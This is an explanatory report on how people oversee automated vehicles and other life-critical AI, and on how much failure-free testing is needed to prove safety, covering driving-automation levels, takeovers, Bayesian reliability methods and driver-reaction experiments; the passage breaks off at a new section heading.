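# Human oversight and proof of reliability in automated driving and other life-critical AI

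## Who oversees an automated vehicle, and what must be shown before release

Automated driving is the use of hardware and software to do some or all of the driving of a road vehicle. Vehicles now in use range from private cars that hold their lane while the owner watches to taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. People oversee both kinds, from different places and with different powers. In human-in-the-loop oversight, a person watches, approves or can override an automated system while it is in use. Hospitals that read scans with artificial intelligence (AI) and airlines that fly on autopilot depend on it. In each field, a regulator has to decide how much evidence to require before release and which people must remain able to step in.

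### One trip in three cars

A car is driving through a city on a dry evening at 50 km/h, just under 14 metres a second. A broken-down van comes into view 40 metres ahead, standing half in the lane. Stopping under hard braking takes about 14 metres, which leaves 26 metres, or a little less than two seconds, for someone or something to detect the van and start braking.

Suppose first that the car has Level 2 driver assistance, in which the system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises continuously and remains responsible. If the software does not react to the van, only the driver can detect the error and act. She has less than two seconds to act, because part of the time goes on working out that the car is not about to brake by itself. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels, states in a public chart reprinted by the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering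 (2021) that the person is driving even when her feet are off the pedals and she is not steering, and that she "must constantly supervise".

In a prototype whose software is intended to do all of the driving, a safety driver sits at the wheel and must take control when the system errs. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), in which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles explains its new rules, describes how this person must monitor the surroundings, the response of the steering and brakes, and the automated system's driving. The safety driver must also be able to take over immediately, so the time available is the same two seconds. But the safety driver is at work and trained for the task, and the developer can study every intervention afterwards.

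The last car is an empty robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger. If its software fails to detect the van, nobody can intervene within two seconds. If the software detects the van and stops, but cannot decide whether to cross the centre line, the car sends a request to an operations centre, where an employee looks at the situation and confirms a way round. The employee can take half a minute because the car is standing still, although the wait holds up traffic and occasionally delays an ambulance. This kind of help does little about problems the software misses, because the software must detect a problem before the car can request help.

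### The driving task and its levels

The common vocabulary for all this comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that most people in the field call by its number, J3016. It starts from the "dynamic driving task", which is the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road, and responding to what happens there. Choosing the destination is not part of it. The levels then record who does which share of the work, and who provides the fallback, meaning the response when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can handle. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), a thesis on vehicle design, tabulates the split, and the three levels that matter most here look like this:

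| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | What the human in the car must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Supervise continuously |
| 3 | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Respond to a request to take over |
| 4 | System | System | System | Nothing, within the stated conditions |

The two levels below these are Level 0, which has no sustained automation, and Level 1, where the system handles steering or speed but not both. Level 5 would be Level 4 without limits on where and when it can operate. A level describes the feature in use, not the whole car, so one car can run at Level 3 on a motorway and Level 2 in town.

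From Level 3 upward, the hardware and software together count as an automated driving system (ADS). *Automated vehicles* (2026) combines several national and international rules into a definition that requires an ADS to obey traffic law, control every reasonably foreseeable traffic situation, and recognise both its own malfunctions and the limits of the conditions it was designed for. Recognising these matters because nobody else in the vehicle is responsible for noticing them while the ADS is driving.

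Those conditions are the operational design domain, or ODD: the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which a system is designed to operate. An ODD can be narrow. The first Level 3 systems on sale in Germany worked only in good weather, on approved motorways, at up to 60 km/h, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). Any claim about how well an ADS performs applies only within its ODD, and a good record on sunny suburban streets is little evidence of how it would perform in snow.

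When an ADS cannot continue the trip, it should bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, a carmakers' guide, gives the example of a Level 4 vehicle confined to a city centre that malfunctions and moves itself to a safe location. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous and describes it as basically where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. Read loosely, the term could cover a car stopped in the fast lane at night as well as one on the hard shoulder. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that J3016 treats stopping in the lane as an example of "failure mitigation", which it separates from reaching a minimal risk condition. A manufacturer's claim that its vehicles always reach a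 minimal risk condition therefore means little unless the manufacturer specifies which kinds of stop count.

### Takeovers and remote help

At Level 3, the person may stop watching the road but must remain ready for a takeover, the passage of control from the automated system to a human. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a guide to the roles in J3016, the ADS detects a failure or an approaching limit of its ODD, issues a "timely" request to intervene, and disengages "an appropriate time" later. The guide gives no figure for either phrase. S&P Global gives 130 km/h as the new top speed under the UN's Level 3 rules, and at that speed a car travels 36 metres during each second of the handover. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) lists, among the taxonomy's known gaps, how to move safely between levels and what should happen when a Level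 3 driver does not respond.

Carmakers are pulling back from Level 3. S&P Global reports that BMW is dropping its system from this year's revised 7 Series, that observers expect Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from the S-Class, and that Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025. It attributes this to high cost, weak demand, slow regulation and the manufacturer's liability while the system drives. The same companies are now selling hands-free Level 2 systems, which leave the driver responsible. So the role spreading fastest among private owners is continuously supervising software that seldom seems to need it.

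Remote help comes in two main forms, remote assistance and remote driving. J3016, as quoted in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of information by a distant person when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS keeps driving throughout, and the human faces no real-time deadline. In remote driving, the distant person steers, brakes or accelerates directly. A remote driver has the same two seconds as someone in the driver's seat, minus the connection delay. The National Transport Commission's *Remote operation of vehicles with an ADS* (2024), an Australian consultation paper, warns that this delay grows with distance and with the number of network devices on the route. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels nearly three metres during a delay of a fifth of a second. The connection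 can also drop, so a remotely supported vehicle still needs an automatic fallback of its own, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*.

### What "oversight" can mean

Companies and officials use the word "oversight" for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Human oversight can mean that a person must approve each action before the system takes it. The National Transport Commission gives the example of a remote assistant who assesses a route suggested by the automated driving system (ADS) and confirms that it is suitable. This gives the person real control over the decision, but it works only when the system can wait, which rules out approving every use of the brakes in city traffic.

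Oversight can also mean watching the system and intervening, as Level 2 drivers and safety drivers do. In this case the system acts unless someone stops it, so a moment's inattention has the same effect as consent. This kind of oversight works only if the person notices a problem in time.

Human oversight can also mean control of a whole fleet through permits, operating limits and recalls. An official who grants a permit does not see individual manoeuvres, and her decisions take effect over days or months rather than seconds. But they apply to every vehicle at once, which is valuable because the vehicles share their software and therefore its defects. Some fleet controls work faster. Under new rules adopted by the California DMV, emergency officials can declare an "avoidance area", and the manufacturer must then direct its vehicles to leave it or stay out. The DMV can also demand information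 about particular incidents after issuing a permit.

Fleet control is not human-in-the-loop oversight, because no person takes part in the trip. But when an empty robotaxi fails to detect a van, fleet control is the only human oversight left, and it comes too late to prevent a collision with that van.

### Reliability, safety and the claim to be proved

Reliability is how rarely a system fails to do its job, and safety is how rarely people get hurt. A more reliable system is often safer, but not always. A robotaxi that stops for every drifting plastic bag is unreliable but may injure hardly anyone. A car that follows its programming perfectly is reliable, but it can still kill a child behind a parked bus if its designers never considered that situation.

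California's reporting rules show how easily a measure of reliability can be mistaken for a measure of safety. Manufacturers with test permits used to report every disengagement, meaning each time the automated mode switched off, whether because of a serious fault or a cautious safety driver. The California DMV has now abandoned that count because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Manufacturers will instead report each time a test driver had to take over because a malfunction or degradation kept the system from driving reliably. This is a better measure because it excludes takeovers made only out of caution, but it still counts failures that harm nobody because the safety driver catches them.

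The human's role is so important to the proof because the human catches the system's errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Level 2 system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 kilometres and its driver catches 999 out of 1,000. One error then gets through every million kilometres. If the driver's attention slips and she catches only 99 out of 100, one gets through every 100,000 kilometres, ten times as often, even though the software hasn't changed. Without a driver, one gets through every 1,000 kilometres. To match its performance with an attentive driver, the software alone would have to make dangerous errors a thousand times less often.

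By the same arithmetic, software that errs a tenth as often brings no benefit if its driver, having seen so few errors, becomes ten times as likely to miss the next one. Researchers use the term "automation complacency" for this decline in checking. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, raises a similar concern when it warns regulators not to underestimate the demands on people who supervise these systems.

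At Level 2, the developer must show that the human and the machine are safe together, so evidence about the software alone is not enough. At Level 4, the developer must show that the machine is safe by itself, or with whatever remote assistance it calls on. If a test fleet with safety drivers aboard covers a million kilometres without a crash, that is evidence about the software and the safety drivers combined. To learn about the software alone, the developer has to work out how each takeover would have ended if nobody had intervened. In a technical report on Level 3 and Level 4 systems, ISO (2020), the international standards body, listed the statistical demonstration of acceptable risk "without driver interaction" and the safety of the system with driver interaction, especially in takeovers, as separate challenges. A Level 3 manufacturer has to meet both challenges.

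Draft UN rules, approved by a working party in January 2026, require an automated driving system (ADS) to be free of unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who drive drunk or exhausted. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that the ADS can safely perform the entire driving task, according to the summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also have audited safety management and keep monitoring performance after release.

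The rules passed their main vote on 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). One of the two legal texts, a regulation, is still pending. A United Nations notice (2026) issued on 30 July gives the countries concerned six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

### The same question for doctors and pilots

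A doctor who reads a scan with AI is in much the same position as the Level 2 driver. The claim that matters to patients is that the doctor finds more disease, with fewer false alarms, with the software than without it. High accuracy on a stored set of images does not establish this, because the doctor may overrule a correct mark or accept a wrong one. If a hospital lets the software clear normal scans that no doctor will see, the claim is about the software alone, as it is for the robotaxi. The doctor has more time than the driver, because the scan does not change while it is being read, and can approve each report before it goes out. But a missed tumour may stay hidden for a year or more, while a driver finds out about a missed hazard at once.

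Pilots monitor the automation and intervene when needed. They usually have more training than motorists and, at cruising height, more time to react, though near the ground they may have only seconds. An airliner also cannot pull over, which is the fallback that Level 4 driving relies on. Someone or something has to keep flying it until it reaches a runway, so a case for removing the pilot has to cover the flight all the way to landing.

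In each of these fields, the human role tends to disappear in steps. California, for example, requires manufacturers to test with a safety driver before they run driverless tests (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2026). Each step removes a person who was catching some of the errors, and usually nobody knows exactly what share. What must a manufacturer, hospital or airline show, and who must be satisfied by it, before that person may look away or leave?

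## Statistical theory: how much failure-free operation proves

The most direct evidence that a driverless car is safe is a long record of driving without serious harm. Elementary probability is enough to calculate how long that record must be. Demonstrating a low death rate takes more driving than any developer can do with a small test fleet before release.

### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a car has the same small probability F of a fatal crash in every mile, and that events in one mile do not affect the next. Its reliability per mile, R, is 1 − F. The probability that it covers n miles without a fatal crash is R^n.

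Now let R be the lowest reliability a regulator would accept. A car that is worse than this has less than an R^n chance of a clean record over n miles. If R^n is 5%, an unsafe car would need unusual luck to pass, and statisticians say that a clean record supports the safety claim with 95% confidence. The confidence C is therefore

C = 1 − R^n

and the distance needed for a given confidence is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

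where ln is the natural logarithm. For very small F, ln(R) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is about −3. So at 95% confidence the required distance is roughly three divided by the failure rate to be ruled out. Ruling out one failure per million miles takes three million clean miles.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this formula to American roads for RAND, a policy research organisation. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet must cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would need 12.5 years. If the regulator accepted 50% confidence, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components, 64 million miles would be enough. If it wanted 99%, the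 fleet would need about 420 million.

"95% confidence" means that a car worse than the benchmark would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The phrase is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the car is safe.

Cars at least as safe as human drivers often fail the test too. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles, so a fleet as safe as they are has only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. A fleet 20% safer has a 9% chance, and one ten times safer still fails about a quarter of the time.

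A developer cannot make up for a failed test by driving further, because extending the test would give an unsafe system extra chances to pass. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) traces the same formula to an annex of ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise even though no component has broken. The annex's example is an emergency braking system that must not brake without cause. If the system brakes without cause before the end of the planned distance, it fails, and the developer may have to modify it and start a new test. A developer can plan from the outset to tolerate one event, but the required distance then increases. For road deaths, it rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

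### Showing an improvement over human drivers

The zero-failure figure is a lower bound because it assumes that no failures occur during the test. Real fleets will eventually have fatal crashes, and the developer must then estimate the fatality rate from the number of deaths. That number varies by chance, and the estimate's relative error shrinks only with the square root of the count. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the true rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence, requires about 96 deaths. If the fleet's true rate equals the human one, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count, which would take the hundred cars 400 years.

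Proving that a fleet is better than human drivers can take more miles still when the improvement is small, because the test then has to separate two rates that lie close together. The required distance is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

where H is the human death rate per mile and λ is the fleet's. The number 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring an improvement to 5%, and 0.842 gives a real improvement an 80% chance of being detected. The gap between the rates is squared in the denominator, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the distance. If the fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, the test takes 11 billion miles. If it is 5% safer, the test takes 215 billion, nearly 10,000 years for the hundred cars.

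The figures are much lower for events that happen more often. Kalra and Paddock give these distances, all at 95% confidence:

| What the test must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
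| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detection | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The human rate changes over time and isn't known exactly, but these calculations treat it as a fixed, known number. The American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at about 1.34 in 2022. The 2022 rate is higher than the one used above, and using it reduces the zero-failure distance to about 224 million miles. Injuries and crashes often go unreported, which adds uncertainty, and allowing for that uncertainty would lengthen the tests.

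The hundred-car fleet is also an assumption, and it is out of date. Two thousand cars driving at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in under eight months, but a company running that many driverless cars on public roads has, for most purposes, already released them.

### The aviation target

Aircraft engineers met the problem earlier and in a more severe form. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, two researchers at NASA, considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10^-9, one in a billion, during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10^10 hours. They worked out how long a tester would expect to wait for a single failure:

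| Copies on test at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, so a proper test would take longer. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are usually too expensive to make more than ten copies.

Such a strict requirement has a practical purpose. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the more familiar aviation requirement of fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour, which is ten times looser than Butler and Finelli's example. Under that requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a much weaker requirement for each would soon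 lead to accidents.

Road travel is far more dangerous than the aviation target allows. At an average of 25 mph, the 2013 death rate was about 270 deaths per billion hours of driving. The two measures count different things, but the comparison explains why proving a road death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, while proving an aviation target takes many thousands of years.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record predicts about the future. They used Bayesian inference, a method that starts from a stated degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer who begins with no useful knowledge of a program and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it survives another t hours is

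t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, then, the program has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. Its chance of surviving another 100 is 91%, and its chance of surviving another 10,000 is 9%. A failure-free record supports confident predictions over periods shorter than the record. An observer needs to have seen a billion failure-free hours to give the program an even chance of surviving another billion.

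### Why repairs and backups do not shorten the test

As developers find and fix the cause of each failure, the times between failures grow longer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to those times and extends it to predict how reliable the latest version is. If the prediction were trustworthy, developers could establish the final version's reliability without testing it for centuries.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of its inputs after its developers removed the first bug, and on fewer than 0.1% after they removed the sixth. A flight-control program handling ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in a ten-hour flight, so its failure probability per input has to be below about 3 in 10^15. According to the fitted curve, the program would reach that level once its developers had removed 23 bugs. But they can remove a bug only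 after it has caused a failure, and at normal running speed the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across all six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the curve holds far beyond the data.

Running tests faster than real time helps with slow systems. Butler and Finelli considered a system that receives one input a minute and supposed it could be tested a thousand times faster than normal. The last bug would still take between 19 and 66 years to appear. Driving software reads its sensors many times a second, so it is closer to flight control than to this slow system.

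Testing finds the faults that cause the most frequent failures first, so further testing brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can introduce a new fault worse than the one it removes, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time.

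Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted growth models to 51 months of disengagements reported by Waymo, the robotaxi company. In a longer version, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) recommend using forecasts from such models to plan a test programme but argue against basing safety decisions on them. That seems right, because a falling disengagement count may mean only that the software has stopped making its most common and mildest errors.

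Another way to seek very high reliability is to combine several moderately reliable parts. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and a voting device follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Part of the reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is likely to fail on it too.

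The shared failures can be common enough to invalidate the claim but too rare to show up in a test. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, the versions fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A 100-year test would most likely include no shared failure.

A car developer who multiplies the miss rates of a camera and a radar runs the same risk, because both might miss the same oddly shaped obstacle. Betschinske and colleagues do list redundancy as a way to reduce test mileage, provided engineers first check for shared causes of failure and account for any they find.

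### New software and new cities

The zero-failure formula assumes that R stays the same during the test. A software update changes R, usually for the better but by an unknown amount. Strictly speaking, miles driven before the update are evidence only about the earlier version. A developer that updated every three months and counted only miles since the last update would need 275 million failure-free miles each quarter.

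Moving to another city has a similar effect even when the software stays the same, since a flaw that appears only on wet tram tracks will never show up in a dry city without trams. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. In 1993 they knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment was, so they could not use a record from one place to predict reliability in another.

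Actual fleets change in both respects. Waymo's 170.7 million driverless miles to December 2025 come from four metropolitan areas, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and its crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 involve three software versions. Combining the data assumes that these differences do not matter, while splitting it leaves less evidence for each combination of area and software version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes a middle position by requiring some road testing of each software version, in an amount that depends on how strong the reasons are for thinking it at least as safe as the previous one.

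### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before a car reaches the road, engineers have usually checked its design, run simulations and perhaps built a simple backup system that can stop it. The zero-failure formula ignores all this. Ordinary Bayesian inference can include it, but requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify so much detail, and with few or no failures on record, the unjustified parts of the prior can determine the result.

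Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao and colleagues begin with two statements that an assessor might be able to defend:

- With probability θ, the car meets an engineering goal ε, a failure rate well below the one to be proved.
- The failure rate cannot be lower than some tiny limit, because even perfect software cannot prevent every tyre or engine failure.

Infinitely many prior distributions fit these statements. The method searches for the one that gives the least confidence, after the test, that the failure rate is below the required level p. If no failures have occurred, that distribution has only two points. It places probability θ on a car that only just meets the goal and the remaining 1 − θ on a car fractionally worse than p. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

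C = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

In the main example, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is a rate a hundred times lower. Before the test, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets the goal, which is odds of 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to slightly more than double the odds. Over 69 million miles, the chance of no deaths is 99% for a car at the goal rate and 47% for a car at the human rate. A test with no deaths therefore multiplies the odds by 2.1, which is just enough. The assessor's prior confidence has reduced the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million.

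If the assessor starts with 10% confidence in the goal, the same calculation gives 476 million miles, well above the figure from the zero-failure formula. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the car is better than its goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower failure rates.

The saving therefore comes almost entirely from the prior belief, which is very strong in this example. Someone who starts out 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is already close to being 95% confident that it is as safe as they are. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such a belief on the proportion of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that later proved sound.

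Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for how far a history of success supports confidence in the next project. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the expected probability of another success after n successes in n projects is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, a developer would need eight earlier systems, all proven successes. By the zero-failure formula, proving that even one car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would take about 27 billion failure-free miles. The belief would have to come mainly from the simplicity of the backup system and the rigour of the checks on it, which are matters of engineering judgement.

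When prior beliefs are strong, a death also greatly increases the mileage needed to support a claim. Suppose a fleet has had one fatal crash and its developer wants to claim a rate below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. A standard Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion miles. The conservative method, with the same 90% prior confidence as before, requires 3.88 billion. The worst-case prior distribution now assigns that 90% to the car being practically perfect. Such a car almost never kills anyone, so one death counts heavily against that belief.

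Zhao and colleagues extend the method to updates and new cities by adding the assessor's confidence, φ, that the new version or place is no worse than the old. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles to support the same claim. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million.

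The last figure is, oddly, more than twice what the old version needed from scratch, because the 90% belief in the engineering goal applied only to the old version. For the new one, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old. A developer with good independent reasons to trust the new version should state them and would then need fewer miles.

More recent work on this problem deals with a change of season. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider one car in one city that has driven through autumn and winter and is about to drive through spring and summer. They count failures per scenario, a short sequence of traffic events, and make these assumptions:

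- For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in no more than 1 scenario in 10,000.
- The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, partly because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.
- The car has had no failures, and the claim to be supported is a summer failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000.

With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the reported confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, and further winter driving adds almost nothing because the assessor is still unsure how the seasons compare. The 1,000 winter scenarios are estimated to be equivalent to about 120 summer ones. Old evidence therefore adds some confidence, but much less than new evidence does, even when the assessor is fairly sure that conditions have become easier.

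The reported figure of 0.844 may be slightly too high. With no winter record, the two-point formula above should apply, and it gives 0.827 under the same assumptions. The paper omits the proof of its theorem, so the source of this small difference is hard to trace. The example concerns a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 scenarios, which is much easier to establish than a rate of deaths. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also assume that the software does not change and leave updates to future work.

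The confidence an assessor can justify also depends on how detailed the records are. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that allows or blocks a car's planned manoeuvre. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Suppose it fails once after a long run without failures. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred can regain 95% confidence after a finite number of further successes, but one with the same prior beliefs who knows which kind of failure occurred may never regain it. This is because those beliefs allow for a monitor that is incapable of that kind of failure, and the worst case places all the prior confidence in that possibility, which a single such failure rules out. The less detailed record gives the more favourable result, even though both calculations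 are meant to be pessimistic. A stronger prior belief, that neither kind of failure can be rarer than some small limit, prevents this permanent loss of confidence, but the assessor needs evidence for it.

### What the theory leaves possible

Proof is feasible for outcomes that happen often. A fleet can show within a few million miles that it injures people no more often than human drivers do, if it injures nobody during the test. If it has some injuries and crashes, as is more realistic, it needs 161 million miles to show a 20% reduction in injuries and 65 million to show the same reduction in crashes. Large working fleets can drive that far, unlike small test programmes.

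A fleet's low injury rate does not prove that its death rate is also low. Among human drivers in 2013 there were about 70 reported injuries for every death, but that ratio reflects human failings such as speeding and drunkenness. Software that avoids most minor collisions might still occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian while driving at full speed. A low injury rate does make a low death rate more believable, but how much more depends on whether the fleet's serious crashes have the same causes as its minor ones.

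Engineers can also break a rare harm into more common steps and measure each one. Suppose that when a car brakes hard unnecessarily, another car is following closely in one case out of ten, and one in ten of those cases ends in a collision. Then one unneeded emergency braking in a hundred causes a collision. The acceptable rate of unneeded braking is therefore a hundred times the acceptable rate of collisions, and the zero-failure distance is a hundred times shorter. But the two proportions now need their own evidence, and they may change when the system changes. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test mileage, including this one, simulation and Bayesian methods. They judged that all ten had substantial gaps or shortcomings and that none could fully replace road testing. Their work received funding from a company in the Continental group, a supplier with an interest in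 shorter tests, which makes the conclusion more persuasive.

Most of the direct evidence about deaths has to come after release. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators plan from the start to revise as evidence arrives. Kalra applied this idea to exemptions from federal vehicle standards in her 2017 testimony to Congress, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*. The limit was then 2,500 vehicles a year for each safety-based exemption, and developers wanted up to 100,000. She proposed starting with a smaller number and raising it once the vehicles in use had demonstrated their safety.

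Littlewood and Strigini's rule can guide the size of each step in a staged deployment. A fleet that has driven ten million miles without a death, with no other evidence of its safety, has a 91% chance of driving the next million without one, but only a 9% chance of doing so for the next hundred million. Small early steps expose few people to risk while there is little evidence, and each step completed without a death justifies a somewhat larger one. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues that formalises this approach. It uses conservative Bayesian inference to set a lower bound on the chance of no failures over a limited future period. Passengers and other road users in the early stages still bear an unmeasured risk, and updating the system between stages makes the earlier miles weaker evidence for the next stage.

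## Experiments on drivers: how well people supervise and take over

Until a fleet has driven far enough to show that its software is safe, someone has to catch the software's errors. Psychologists doubted this arrangement long before cars could steer themselves. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where a computer did the routine work and a human operator supervised it. She argued that the operator's contribution may matter more as automation advances, because designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, much of which is rare and difficult.

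Automation also leaves operators less prepared for those rare cases. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. (Researchers now look for a similar loss of skill among doctors who work with AI.) The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. According to Bainbridge, manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to build one, but someone who must take over at once acts on very little information.

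Bainbridge cites experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this problem, because they can copy down readings without taking them in.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need a human, may need the most operator training. She thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds, and that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Motorists driving manually respond to hazards within a couple of seconds, but they already have their hands on the wheel and know what is around them. A Level 2 driver may have neither advantage, and usually has no training beyond an ordinary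 licence.

### How long a takeover takes

In a takeover, the driver notices an alarm or a hazard, works out what it means, chooses a response, gets hands and feet back to the controls, and brakes or steers. Researchers usually time the whole sequence, up to the driver's first input. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These gave 520 average times, one for each group and condition. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

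At 50 km/h, a car travels 38 metres in 2.72 seconds. The driver who came upon the broken-down van had less than two seconds before she needed to brake. In urgent conditions, usually with a collision no more than eight seconds away, the mean takeover time was still 2.25 seconds.

Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, and the average differences show what slows people down:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
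|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| More time available before the limit | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Alarm compared with no alarm | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Sound or vibration compared with a visual alarm only (few studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |

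Drivers take back control more slowly when they have more time. In one study that gave them a 60-second countdown, they took about 20 seconds on average, presumably because nothing forced them to hurry. A slow takeover can therefore come from calmly checking the mirrors, and a fast one from panic.

The averages probably understate how long real drivers take to respond. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and practice makes drivers much faster. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded. Crashes come from the slowest responses, such as when a driver has fallen asleep, and Zhang and colleagues caution that their figures cannot be used to establish how much warning is safe.

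How quickly a driver takes over is also a poor measure of how well they do it. In one simulator experiment, drivers received a request to take over either five or seven seconds before reaching an obstacle. Both groups could take over within a couple of seconds. But drivers with only five seconds braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots, so they were more likely to create a new danger for the traffic behind them.

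### Seeing a hazard and not acting

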